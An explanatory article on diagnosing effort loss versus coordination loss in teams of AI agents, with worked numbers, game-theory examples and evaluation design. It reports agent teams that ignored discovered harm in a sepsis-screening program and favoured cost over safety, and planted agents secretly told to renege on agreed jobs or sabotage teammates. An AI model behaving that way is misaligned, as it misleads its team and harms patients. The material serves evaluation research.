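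The *safety score* was the share of sepsis patients that the program treated. It measures how the agents traded safety against cost, and is a poor measure of how much work they did. A one-line program that treats everyone would score 100 percent, while a team that worked hard to meet the budget could score at most 50 percent. If the team scores lower than the single agent, the difference is therefore not process loss in Steiner's sense. The single agent's score represents the behaviour that Srinivasan and colleagues want teams to preserve, not an estimate of potential performance.

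Compared with a single agent, the team scored about 59 points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. With the two less capable models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gaps were only about 1 point and 5 points.

Four of the treatments were a group chat for all nine agents, a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the job, a *designated safety lead*, and the specification and lead together. The lead was one of the eight coders. It was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file to fix a problem. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over the untreated team, with about 30 runs in a typical cell:

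| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

For Opus 4.6, the problem seems clearly to be missing responsibility, because the lead closed the whole gap and the chat had no effect. For Mythos Preview, the chat and the lead each closed most or all of the gap. Their gains add up to 133 points, more than twice the gap, so they can't be separate parts of one loss. Either treatment may have been enough to get somebody to look at the finished program.

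The lead also raised the Mythos Preview team to 19 points above the single agent. In brainstorming, by contrast, Stroebe and Diehl report in a later review that even the most successful remedies for turn-taking only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. A treatment that only removes a loss should raise performance to about that level, so one that raises it well above has probably also changed what the agents are trying to achieve. Srinivasan and colleagues allow for this by also testing a single agent given two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, and they count a treatment as successful if the team scores between the two single agents.

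The other treatments didn't reliably close the gap. In some teams, dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager had to approve each coder's modules, with either ordinary or safety-focused instructions. In others, every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, or had to report any concern to the manager.

### Who tested the program, and who fixed it

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could also deal with it. They looked for it by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program on real data and seen it miss sepsis cases. If one had, Claude also recorded whether any agent tried to fix the problem, said another agent should, or argued that it didn't need fixing. An agent that did none of these was classed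 as ignoring the problem.

Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. This is surprising because a team of nine had nine chances to meet each criterion. However, the annotator had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. It had to support each positive label with a quotation from the transcript, which limits invented evidence but doesn't prevent selective reading.

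A mediation analysis then estimated how much of each gain passed through these behaviours. The table pools all five models and shows the gain over the untreated team, in percentage points, as the regression takes account of each behaviour in turn:

| | Total gain | After testing | After discovery | After fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
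| Group chat | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.0 | 62% |

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the explained shares, unlike the total gains, aren't causal estimates.

The last step is also a problem because the annotator counted an attempted fix only if it aimed to catch more sepsis cases. An agent that rewrote the program five times to cut costs got no credit. Attempted fixes therefore partly measure which goal the agents chose to pursue, and runs in which agents pursued safety would be expected to have higher safety scores. Testing and discovery explain only about 7 of the single agent's 24 points, and attempted fixes explain another 13, so the evidence that agents left a problem to one another is weaker than the 84 percent suggests.

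The safety document raised the score with almost no contribution from testing, discovery or fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own modules, whereas a shared specification normally helps agents fit their parts together. An evaluator who classified the document as a coordination treatment without checking how it worked would have reached the wrong diagnosis.

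The results also depend on the task. The same kind of team built a news recommendation program meant to avoid misinformation and attract views. The single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the team on average across the five models. The safety lead recovered only 1.5 of those points, while the document with a lead recovered 8.5. Testing, discovery and fixing explained 16 percent of the single agent's advantage, and that estimate was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points.

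### Obedience that looks like indifference

A coder that finishes its module and ignores a fault elsewhere may be doing what its instructions ask, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. Developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' files on its own initiative can also cause harm. The single agent is assigned the whole program, so it has no boundary between its own files and another agent's.

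If the manager never assigned the final test to anyone, eight coders can each do all of their assigned work and still leave the program untested. The missing test is then a coordination failure rather than effort loss, because the fault lies in how the manager divided the job.

The treatment that made every coder responsible offers some evidence that obedience isn't the whole explanation. Those coders had explicit instructions to fix any safety problem they saw, in any module. If narrow assignments were the only cause of the gap, these instructions should have closed it, but they didn't. The coders may still have given more weight to the manager's task descriptions, which covered one module each. A better test would put the instruction to fix any problem in the task descriptions.

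### More messages, more work, a lower score

The simulated data-analysis teams in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* are a closer example of ordinary process loss, because the score measures the quality of the team's answer. The three-member team, made up of an AI agent, a simulated data specialist and a simulated researcher, was the busiest but scored the lowest. All three members ran on DeepSeek V3.2, so a weaker model in one role can't explain the low score.

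The researchers added two kinds of structure. With *shared group memory*, the team began by writing down who knew what, who would do what, and what evidence the answer needed. With *approval gates*, certain actions took effect only after a particular participant approved them. In the full version, the team used its shared memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. For the three-person team, the averages over 38 archaeology tasks were:

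| Structure | Work actions | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.1 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 8.5 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Gates only | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.64 |
| Both | 7.9 | 18 | 0.76 |

The full structure raised the score by 0.13 but barely changed the number of work actions. The team with only shared memory took the most work actions, yet it scored lower than the team with the full structure. So more work doesn't explain the improvement, at least if each action takes about the same effort.

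One pair of transcripts shows what may have changed. A team had to find the century in which copper had its first peak. Without the structure, the data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent kept using its own method and answered the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th. With the structure, the specialist's check came before the agent revised its calculation, and the team answered correctly. The specialist made an effort both times, but without the structure its advice didn't affect the answer, so this was a coordination loss.

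The comparison is less clear for the structure as a whole. Each average has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance. The separate gains from memory and gates add up to 0.07, about half the gain from using both, but the gates differed between the two versions. The researchers fixed the approvers in the gates-only version, whereas teams with both memory and gates chose their own. For this reason, the researchers warn against treating the partial versions as clean tests of each component.

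Approval gates also change responsibility. A specialist that must approve an edit has a reason to examine it carefully, and in the three-person team the simulated people's own work rose from 1.6 to 2.2 actions when the team had the full structure. To separate this effect from that of communication, the evaluator could show every proposed edit to the same specialist at the same moment, with the same chance to comment, but without requiring approval. If scores improve as much, getting the edit to the right participant in time is enough. If they improve only when the specialist has to decide, responsibility matters too.

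### Separating a leader from a meeting point

Like approval gates, a named lead changes both responsibility and coordination. The safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams* was assigned safety as its job, which should raise effort. It also brought eight modules together in one place, where someone could check whether they worked as a whole and change any that was at fault. A group of willing agents that lacked only such a place would also have improved.

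Group chat is ambiguous in the same way, because it carries information and also shows teammates when an agent is silent. In the sepsis experiment, the chat improved testing and fixing in Mythos Preview teams, so Srinivasan and colleagues group it with the lead as a treatment for diffusion of responsibility.

Making every coder responsible partly separates the two explanations, because it adds responsibility without creating a single point of coordination. It didn't close the gap, but that doesn't prove that the lead worked by improving coordination. When eight agents are equally responsible, each can still leave the problem to the other seven, so the instruction may never have given any of them the sense of responsibility that a sole lead has.

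The missing control is an *integrator*, a coder whom the evaluator would ask to run the complete program on the training data, report the results to the manager and edit any file that prevents the modules from working together. The integrator would have the same tools, budget, access and schedule as the lead. The evaluator would tell the lead, in one additional sentence, that it alone is responsible for whether the program meets the safety goal. The integrator would get a sentence of equal length that mentions the same goal without making anyone responsible for it.

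| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Integrator and lead both close the gap | The team needed a place where the modules came together |
| Only the lead closes it, and the integrator saw the failures but left them alone | Nobody took responsibility for fixing them |
| Only the lead closes it, and the integrator never ran the program | The integrator didn't do its job, so the comparison is inconclusive |
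| Neither closes it | The cause lies elsewhere, or both treatments were too weak |

The opposite control, a coder that is responsible but has no special role in joining the modules, is harder to build. Once it is told that the whole program's safety depends on it, it will probably run the program and contact the other coders, and so take on that role anyway. If the evaluator forbids this, the agent has a responsibility it can't fulfil.

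The evaluator can also use an integrator in a team that is losing output rather than safety by changing the sentence that assigns responsibility. In the coding team, one agent would merge everyone's files every ten minutes and post the list of failed tests. In half of the runs, it would also be solely responsible for the number of finished subtasks. The evaluator should subtract the integrator's merging time from the time it has for its own subtasks, because otherwise a successful integrator would look like it had stopped working.

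## Cases in which low effort and poor coordination are hard to tell apart

Treatments for effort and coordination distinguish the two losses most clearly when the losses have separate causes. But in some teams one loss causes the other, and in others an agent does less than it would alone because the team needs less from it.

### When low effort is the coordination failure

Suppose four agents each write one part of a program that is only as reliable as its least reliable part. Each agent $i$ chooses an effort level $e_i$ from 0 to 10 and receives

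$$u_i = a \min_j e_j - b e_i, \qquad a > b > 0,$$

which is $a$ times the lowest effort in the team minus $b$ times its own. Economists call this the minimum-effort game.

Let $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If all four agents choose effort 10, each earns $2 \times 10 - 10 = 10$. If one drops to 3, it earns 3 and the others earn $2 \times 3 - 10 = -4$, so they will probably drop to 3 as well. Everyone then earns 3, and no agent can do better by changing alone. An agent that moves up to 4 earns 2, because the lowest effort is still 3, and an agent that moves down to 2 also earns 2.

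These agents aren't free riding, because in the minimum-effort game an agent that expects the others to choose 10 does best by choosing 10. By contrast, a worker who gets a quarter of the team's output gains by stopping early even if everyone else works hard.

Steiner's accounting gives a confusing picture of this team. An agent working alone would choose 10, so the potential is 40 units of effort. Count each agent's effort as useful only up to the lowest level in the team:

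| | Effort levels | Total effort ($W$) | Useful effort ($A$) | Effort loss | Coordination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent drops | 10, 10, 10, 3 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| The others follow | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 0 |

The team loses 28 units in both the early and later rounds. At first, most of the loss comes from wasted work. Once the agents stop wasting work, all of it comes from low effort. An evaluator who saw only the later rounds would find four agents holding back and no sign of a coordination problem.

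*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiments. People in such games tend to settle on low effort within five to ten rounds, according to the summary in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes the players as uncertain only about one another's choices. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) argues that this uncertainty appears to drive the results. Economists disagree about how common such failures are, inside or outside the laboratory.

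### Changing what an agent expects

If uncertainty about teammates causes the low effort, an evaluator should be able to remove that uncertainty without changing the payoffs. She can group one agent with three scripts that always choose 10, and tell the agent that they always do. An agent that chose a low number only because its teammates might be unreliable should now choose 10. If it still chooses 3, it is either holding back or failing to understand the game, and a few solo rounds would help show which.

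Changing the payoffs is less informative. Suppose an agent's estimate is that its teammates will all choose 10 with probability $p$, and that otherwise the lowest of them will choose 3. It does better with 10 than with 3 if

$$p > \frac{b}{a}.$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, an agent needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its teammates will work. If the evaluator cuts $b$ to 0.2, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Effort would probably rise, but it could also rise in a team whose members fully expected one another to work and were holding back only to avoid the effort.

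The same condition explains why effort can fall as a team grows even if nobody loafs. If each teammate independently chooses 10 with probability $q$, an agent with three teammates should choose 10 only if $q^3 > 0.5$, which means $q$ must exceed 0.79. With nine teammates, $q$ must exceed 0.93. An agent that is 85 percent sure that each teammate will choose 10 will work hard in a team of four and hold back in a team of ten. On a task like this, the evaluator shouldn't attribute a decline in effort with team size to social loafing until she has tested the agent with the scripted teammates.

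### Language models in the minimum-effort game

Kumar and colleagues ran this game, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, on 41 open-weight models. Ten players in two groups of five chose efforts for five rounds, and the minimum was taken over all ten. The models did much better than people usually do, with 64 percent of play within 20 percent of the best outcome. In a game about sharing a common pool of tokens, where each player gains by taking more, 0.5 percent of play came that close.

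Choosing 10 doesn't establish that a model expected the others to cooperate. The standard prompt told the players that everyone would do best if they all chose 10, and warned that this required trust. A model could pick 10 simply because the prompt had mentioned it. A reworded prompt without that sentence made no clear difference overall, but the comparison pooled all six games in the study and could hide a difference in this one.

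Some of the highest effort choices may also reflect a habit of choosing large numbers. Several small models chose between 9.9 and 10 in the minimum-effort game. They also took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, where taking none was best for the group. In the disaster fund game, they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round when the fund needed only about 1.25 from each player. A version of the minimum-effort game in which low numbers meant high effort would separate this habit from cooperation.

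The researchers then had teams of the same models analyse datasets and write scientific reports on a shared budget. On scales from 0 to 1, reports by models whose effort in the game was one standard deviation higher scored 0.019 higher for accuracy, but 0.039 lower for quality and 0.096 lower for completeness. The association with completeness was no longer distinguishable from zero in a robustness check. Kumar and colleagues treat all three associations as predictive rather than causal, because the models also differ in other ways. A high effort score in the game is at best weak evidence that a model will work hard in a real team.

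In another of their games, an evaluator could easily confuse the two problems. Ten workers in two groups draw units from a shared pool "for productive effort", and each unit lowers the worker's payoff by one. The qualities of a group's members are multiplied together, so a single worker who draws nothing ruins the group's result, but every unit drawn also shrinks the pool that both groups need. If all ten workers draw 6 units, both groups barely succeed and each worker earns 14. If all draw 10, both groups still succeed, but each worker earns only 10.

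Models that drew more units wrote worse reports on all three measures. Agents in this game exert effort by drawing units, so the result fits overuse of a shared resource better than low effort. The paper's introduction, however, describes these models as ones that "withdraw from multiplicative team production", which sounds like low effort.

### Idle because a teammate has it covered

An agent may be right to do nothing. If one coding agent is already fixing a bug, a second agent that starts on the same bug will probably just duplicate the fix.

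*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) studied teams that revise their own instructions, notes and roles between batches of practice tasks. One team had a planner, a developer and four readers, all running on the same strong model, and worked on programming tasks with large codebases. Only the planner could decide on changes to the team. Within two rounds of revision, the team no longer had a developer, and a rule assigned implementation to the planner.

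| | Roles active per task | Model calls per task | Ran out of time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 3.20 | 73.3 | 23.2% | 63.0% |
| Revised team | 1.00 | 18.3 | 4.4% | 87.2% |

The same model trained alone reached 74.4 percent, so the planner seems to have gained something from training in the team. But the planner's learned instructions changed along with the roles, and the researchers trained each kind of team only once. With a different learning method, the same starting team also shrank to about one active role, but its success rate fell to 56.2 percent, so having the other roles idle was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

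Much of the improvement may have come from saving time, because tasks that hit the 15-minute limit counted as failures. The original team succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks it finished ($63.0/76.8$). At that rate, finishing 95.6 percent of tasks would give a success rate of 78 percent, so fewer timeouts could account for about 15 of the 24 points gained. Hwang and colleagues also ran up to six tasks at once on shared hardware, and they acknowledge that extra active agents may have slowed every agent's calls.

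They describe the inactive members as stepping back, and contrast them with people, who may loaf beside more capable colleagues. But in their software, the member in charge decides which others to start. An agent that nobody starts has no opportunity to work, so its inactivity is neither reduced effort nor good judgment.

A strong agent's ability can go unused in the same way. In another experiment, a web-search agent on the strong model worked under a leader running on a model with 2 billion parameters. The team answered 3.3 percent of questions, while the strong model alone answered 51.7 percent. In 61 of 120 sessions the leader never submitted an answer, because it kept starting agents and sending them incomplete messages. In a version of the team led by the strong agent, that agent handled 118 of 120 sessions by itself and the success rate rose to 65.8 percent.

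When an agent is running but does little, the evaluator can make it work and check whether the score rises. She can also stop the teammate that was covering the job, in a way the agent can see, and check whether the agent takes over.

| Score rises if the agent works | Agent takes over when its teammate stops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Useful idleness |
| No | No | Harmless for now, but the agent is not a reliable reserve |
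| Yes | Yes | The agent wrongly treated the job as covered, which is a coordination problem |
| Yes | No | Effort loss, if the agent can do the job alone |

She should make the agent work on whatever it would choose for itself, because handing it the most useful unclaimed subtask would also improve the team's coordination.

### Stopping after a request fails

An agent may also stop working because of an earlier coordination failure. Suppose a coding agent works at its solo rate of 10 subtasks an hour and finishes three in 18 minutes. It then asks a teammate for the format of a file, gets no answer, asks twice more, and does nothing for the rest of the hour.

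The hourly total shows seven missing subtasks and an agent that was idle most of the time. The order of events suggests that the agent became idle after the request went unanswered. If the agent had slowed down at minute 10, before the request, the request could not have caused the slowdown. An agent that had learned in training to leave the work to a partner that shares its reward would probably contribute little from the start.

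The evaluator also has to know what else the agent could have done. Suppose only two of the seven subtasks needed the file format. Those two are a coordination loss because the agent was blocked on them. The other five are an effort loss because the agent could have finished them, even though a coordination failure triggered the loss. A quick reply might recover all seven subtasks, and an instruction to continue with other work might recover five. Adding these figures to get 12 would count the same five subtasks twice.

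Timing alone doesn't prove that the silence caused the stop, because by minute 18 the agent also has a longer history to read and may have run out of easy subtasks. For a better test, evaluators can copy the run at the moment of the first request. In one copy a script sends the correct reply, and in the other nobody answers. Both copies have the same history, so a consistent difference in later work, over enough repetitions, comes from the reply. In a third copy, the reply could arrive at minute 40. If the agent then resumes work, it was waiting. Otherwise, it may have given up, or the software may have shut it out, as happened to the clinic agents that sent five empty replies in a row.

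Failed communication can make agents look busy instead of idle. In the software that Hwang and colleagues used, ordinary messages reach an agent only while it is waiting. Without a safeguard, agents sent the same message hundreds or thousands of times and never received a reply because they never waited. The researchers therefore changed the software so that any agent that repeated itself exactly had to wait for a new message. The same communication failure would look like frantic activity in a log from the first version and inactivity in a log from the second.

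### Working harder to cover for others

Low effort can also be missing from the total. Suppose two agents finish 10 subtasks each when they work alone. In a team, one finishes four and the other makes up the difference with 16. Their combined effort loss is

$$(10 - 4) + (10 - 16) = 0,$$

and the team's score matches its potential. Psychologists call the second agent's extra work *social compensation*. To see it, the evaluator has to compare each member with its own solo record before adding anything up.

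In *Social Loafing and Social Compensation*, Williams and Karau (1991) asked people to think of uses for an object and write each one on a slip of paper, which went into either a personal box or a box shared by the group. People who scored low on a trust questionnaire produced more ideas for the shared box than for their own, while more trusting people produced fewer.

Trusting people may differ from others in many ways, so the second experiment changed expectations directly. While the experimenter was out of the room, a confederate remarked that he did or did not plan to work hard. The participants believed the task was related to intelligence, so they had a reason to care about the result. Those who expected little from their partner worked harder in the group than people did alone.

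In the third experiment, the confederate instead said that he was good or bad at such tasks. The researchers also varied how important the study seemed by having the experimenter be either a serious graduate student or an undergraduate who made it clear she was only finishing a course. People compensated for a partner who claimed to be bad at the task, but only when the study seemed important.

Expecting little from a partner thus led people to do more, since every extra idea in a shared box counts. The same expectation leads people to do less in the minimum-effort game, where effort above the lowest level is wasted. An evaluator should therefore work out how contributions combine before predicting how a change in expectations will affect effort.

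In a pseudo-team test, the prompt should describe the teammates' ability. If a model does two fewer subtasks when it assumes its teammates are strong and two more when it assumes they are weak, a prompt that mentions teammates without describing them could have no average effect.

To test whether an agent in a real team compensates for a slow partner, an evaluator can replace the partner with a script that finishes either four or 10 subtasks and leave the agent free to respond. The list has to be long enough that the team doesn't run out of subtasks in either case. Otherwise, the agent will finish more with the slower partner just because more subtasks are left. Limiting the agent to its usual solo token budget should then show how much the slow partner lowers the team's score. If the agent was using more tokens to finish 16 subtasks when the script finished four, it will go back to about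 10, and the team's score will drop from 20 to about 14.

One member of a team can produce more without compensating for the others. In one team that Hwang and colleagues trained, the web-search agent took charge and did most of the work itself, and success rose from 48.3 to 74.2 percent. The team averaged 19.4 model calls per question, slightly fewer than the 22.6 that the same model made alone before training, so better instructions and fewer handovers are more likely explanations for the gain than extra effort.

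### Does "effort" make sense for a model?

A sceptic could object that reduced effort is a human idea that doesn't fit language models. A person who shouts less loudly in a group saves breath, but a language model has no physical effort to save, and it generates each token by the same procedure whether or not the prompt mentions teammates. A prompt about a team is a different input, so a different output is to be expected, and nothing makes the solo output the model's "full" effort.

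The objection is right about motives, but evaluators can diagnose reduced effort without attributing motives to the agent. They need to find a difference between what the agent does alone and what it does in a team when the same useful work is available, and an intervention that changes this difference without improving coordination. Suppose an agent finishes 10 subtasks alone and eight in a team, then 10 in the team once the prompt says that nobody else will do them. Whatever the evaluator calls the loss, she has found two subtasks that better file-sharing would not have recovered.

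An agent's measured effort loss in a team depends on the prompt used for its solo baseline. Suppose its output is 8 in the team and 10 alone, but adding "be thorough" to the solo prompt raises the solo figure to 12. The effort loss could then be two or four, depending on which solo prompt the evaluator uses. The evaluator should use the same wording in the solo and team prompts and report the loss relative to that wording. If "be thorough" also raises the team figure to 12, there is no loss under that prompt. Because an effort loss is specific to the instructions a model was given, it doesn't justify calling the model lazy.

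The test can also provide evidence against the low-effort label. If the agent's output recovers only when the evaluator shortens its message history, and irrelevant text of the same length degrades its output just as much in solo runs, then the agent was losing track of its task. In that case, an instruction to try harder would only lengthen its input.

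## A complete test worked through with numbers

An evaluator can separate the coding team's two losses by running the team under four conditions and comparing the scores. The scores in this example are invented.

She prepares 34 software projects and runs the team on each project once under every condition. Each agent gets its own list of 15 subtasks, more than it can finish in an hour. An agent working alone finishes about 10. Every project has enough subtasks ready at any time for all four agents to work at once, so the team's potential is 40 subtasks.

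The conditions differ in two ways. The first is whether the work needs coordination. When it does, the agents share files, rely on one another's functions and merge their code. When it doesn't, each agent has a private copy of the project, and a script has already supplied everything its teammates would have written.

The second is accountability. Under ordinary team conditions, the prompt describes the agent as one of four and states that the evaluator will score the team's total. Under solo-like accountability, the prompt states that nobody else will do the agent's subtasks and that the evaluator will compare the agent's output with its solo record. Models, tools and budgets stay the same, much as *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) changed a single link of authority in a team and kept everything else fixed.

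The average number of finished subtasks is:

| | No coordination needed | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|
| Solo-like accountability | 40 | 26 |
| Ordinary team conditions | 32 | 22 |

The 32 comes from a pseudo-team, and the 22 from the real team.

The evaluator can't use the solo-like prompt to tell agents that they are alone, because agents that share files can see their teammates' work. The evaluator therefore adds a fifth condition, in which agents work alone with a plain prompt. If these agents also total 40, the accountability wording hasn't pushed anyone above normal effort. If they total 36, the wording accounts for half of the apparent effort loss of 8.

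She also checks the logs to see how much code the agents wrote. Agents who are as accountable as solo agents should write about 40 subtasks' worth of code whether or not the work needs coordination. If they write only 34 when it does, then reduced effort accounts for 6 of the 14 subtasks lost in the drop from 40 to 26, and accountability has not kept effort constant.

### Two routes from 40 to 22

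The evaluator can get from 40 to 22 in two ways. She can switch to ordinary team conditions first and then add the need for coordination, or she can do it the other way round:

| Order | Effort loss | Coordination loss |
|---|---|---|
| Team conditions first (40, 32, 22) | 8 | 10 |
| Coordination first (40, 26, 22) | 4 | 14 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 12 |

Both routes account for all 18 missing subtasks, and both use correct arithmetic. They disagree because the effort loss is 8 when the work needs no coordination but only 4 when it does. The difference between those two figures is the *interaction*:

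$$(40 - 32) - (26 - 22) = 4.$$

Most of this interaction follows from simple proportions, as with the shouting men. Fully accountable agents lose 35 percent of their work when they have to coordinate, so holding back eight subtasks should lower the score by about 5.2, but it lowers it by only 4. The remaining 1.2 may be due to chance, or agents that edit fewer files may clash less often.

Economists have the same problem when they divide a change in income inequality between two causes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the two versions of a standard formula assign the interaction to different causes, so they agree only if the interaction is zero. A popular solution is to average over every order of the causes, which *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) connects to the Shapley value. Here, averaging splits the interaction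 equally between effort and coordination, assigning two of the four subtasks to each.

An equal division is a convention, though, and it can mislead anyone who has to decide what to fix. Effort accounts for 44 percent of the loss by one route, 22 percent by the other, and 33 percent on average. A developer who reads that effort caused a third of the loss will expect better accountability to recover 6 subtasks, but it will recover 4 if the agents still clash and 8 if someone has already stopped the clashes.

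The evaluator should instead report how many subtasks each change would recover from the real team's 22. Solo-like accountability alone recovers 4, and removing the need for coordination alone recovers 10. Doing both recovers 18, which is 4 more than the two separate gains combined. These figures are upper limits for most practical remedies. A file lock, for example, prevents some clashes but doesn't give every agent a private copy of the project.

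### Planting a known fault

Before trusting this diagnosis, the evaluator should test her method on *positive controls*, which are cases where she already knows the right answer. She needs at least two, one for each kind of loss. In the first, she secretly tells one agent to finish three fewer subtasks than it could. In the second, a program removes details such as file formats from some of the agents' messages.

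If the method works, the results should look roughly like this:

| | Solo-like, no coordination | Team conditions, no coordination | Solo-like, coordination | Real team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 40 | 32 | 26 | 22 |
| One agent told to do less | 40 | 29 | 26 | 20 |
| Messages lose details | 40 | 32 | 20 | 17 |

The real team's score falls in both controls, so it doesn't show the cause. The cause is clear from the two middle columns, where low effort lowers only the pseudo-team's score and bad messages lower only the score of the accountable agents that have to coordinate.

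The agent should get the secret instruction only under ordinary team conditions. If it got the instruction in every condition, its solo-like score would fall too, and the method would classify its reduced effort as lower capability.

Planting a communication fault also takes some care. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 runs with faults in the messages between agents. They excluded 318 runs from their analysis because those runs ended before the fault could occur. They also sent the messages of fault-free teams through the same interception software to make sure the software wasn't causing the failures.

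A fault can also be introduced successfully but do no harm. In one of the team layouts that Zhou and colleagues tested, a worker's evidence reached the deciding agent by two routes. When the message on one route was lost, teams still succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of the website-administration tasks they could normally complete. In two layouts without a second route, the same loss reduced success to zero. An evaluator who planted this fault in the first layout might wrongly conclude that her method couldn't detect coordination loss, when the fault had caused hardly any.

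Missing messages are also a fairly easy test, because an agent that receives nothing often stops or reports an error. Among failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76.2 percent for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. The evaluator should therefore plant incomplete messages as well as missing ones.

She should also start from tasks the team can do. Both *Aegis* (2025) and *SSCBench* (2026) plant faults only where an agent has already succeeded without them, which makes it less likely that an existing weakness will be mistaken for a planted fault.

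Anyone who reads transcripts as part of the method needs the same blinding as other annotators. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) mixed ten types of fault with fault-free runs and removed all labels before diagnosis. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) comes closer to planting an idle member. It disables one agent so that it returns only a placeholder, and asks an observer whether that agent's contribution is present, missing or indeterminate. An agent that does nothing is much easier to notice than one that finishes seven subtasks instead of ten, so the evaluator should test the smaller reduction as well.

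### Bad apples in the kitchen

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested whether a team's own members could detect a planted teammate. Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, had 180 seconds to make and serve soup in a version of Overcooked. In some teams, the second player had one of three secret instructions:

- The *Reneger* agreed to do its job in the chat and then did a different one.
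- The *Misallocator* did its own job and also took over parts of its teammates' jobs.
- The *Disruptor* left ingredients on random tables instead of taking them where the next player needed them.

To check that the instructions worked, Heo and his co-authors wrote rules that detected each kind of violation from the logs, without using the secret instructions. Each planted agent committed its intended violation in about 30 percent of the relevant steps, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the same player in a healthy team. Any evaluator who plants an agent should run a similar check.

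None of the planted agents was told to do less work, and the Misallocator was told to do more. The experiment therefore covers several kinds of coordination failure but doesn't show whether anyone would notice low effort. To test that, a fourth planted agent could do its own job correctly but pause before each action.

Teammates nearly always named the planted player, but they often couldn't say what was wrong. The table shows the share of games in which at least one message met each standard:

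| Planted agent | Message directed a correction at the agent | The same message also described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor was the agent named most often, but the problem it caused was rarely diagnosed compared with those of other agents. In 64 of 90 games, its teammates repeated a request, such as asking for tomato slices, without adding information. They had noticed that an ingredient was missing but not that the second player had left it on the wrong table. An evaluator testing a method should therefore score naming the right agent separately from naming the right cause.

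The high naming rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Heo and colleagues coded the chat only for teams with a planted agent, so there is no false-alarm rate for comparison. When the game software detected a bottleneck, the prompt also included an instruction to address a specific player by name. Even in a team without a planted agent, teammates would probably have asked the second player for something at some point.

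False alarms can greatly reduce a team's output. In a further experiment, a stronger prompt told agents to name whoever was responsible for a problem, describe it and give an instruction. The average for healthy teams fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure and interrupted one another. The average for teams with a Disruptor rose from 2.7 to 4.8. However, an appendix gives the weaker-prompt averages as 7.4 for healthy teams and 4.7 for Disruptor teams. If those figures are right, healthy teams still declined substantially, but Disruptor teams barely improved.

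The evaluator's method can have the same problem. Suppose it flags a low-effort agent in 90 percent of the runs that contain one, and wrongly flags an agent in 30 percent of the runs that don't. If 10 percent of all runs contain a low-effort agent, then 100 runs would produce 9 correct flags and 27 false ones, so only a quarter of the flags would be correct.

### The run is the unit of analysis

The 34 projects give the evaluator 34 runs in each condition. Each run has four agents, so she also has 136 individual scores per condition. Those scores are not independent, because agents in the same run share files and messages, and one broken file can lower all four scores. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* is a 2026 paper on this problem.

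If the scores of any two agents in a run have a correlation of 0.3, the 136 scores contain about as much information as $136/(1 + 3 \times 0.3)$, or 72, independent ones. Treating them all as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the correlation between questions on the same passage made the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, three times as large.

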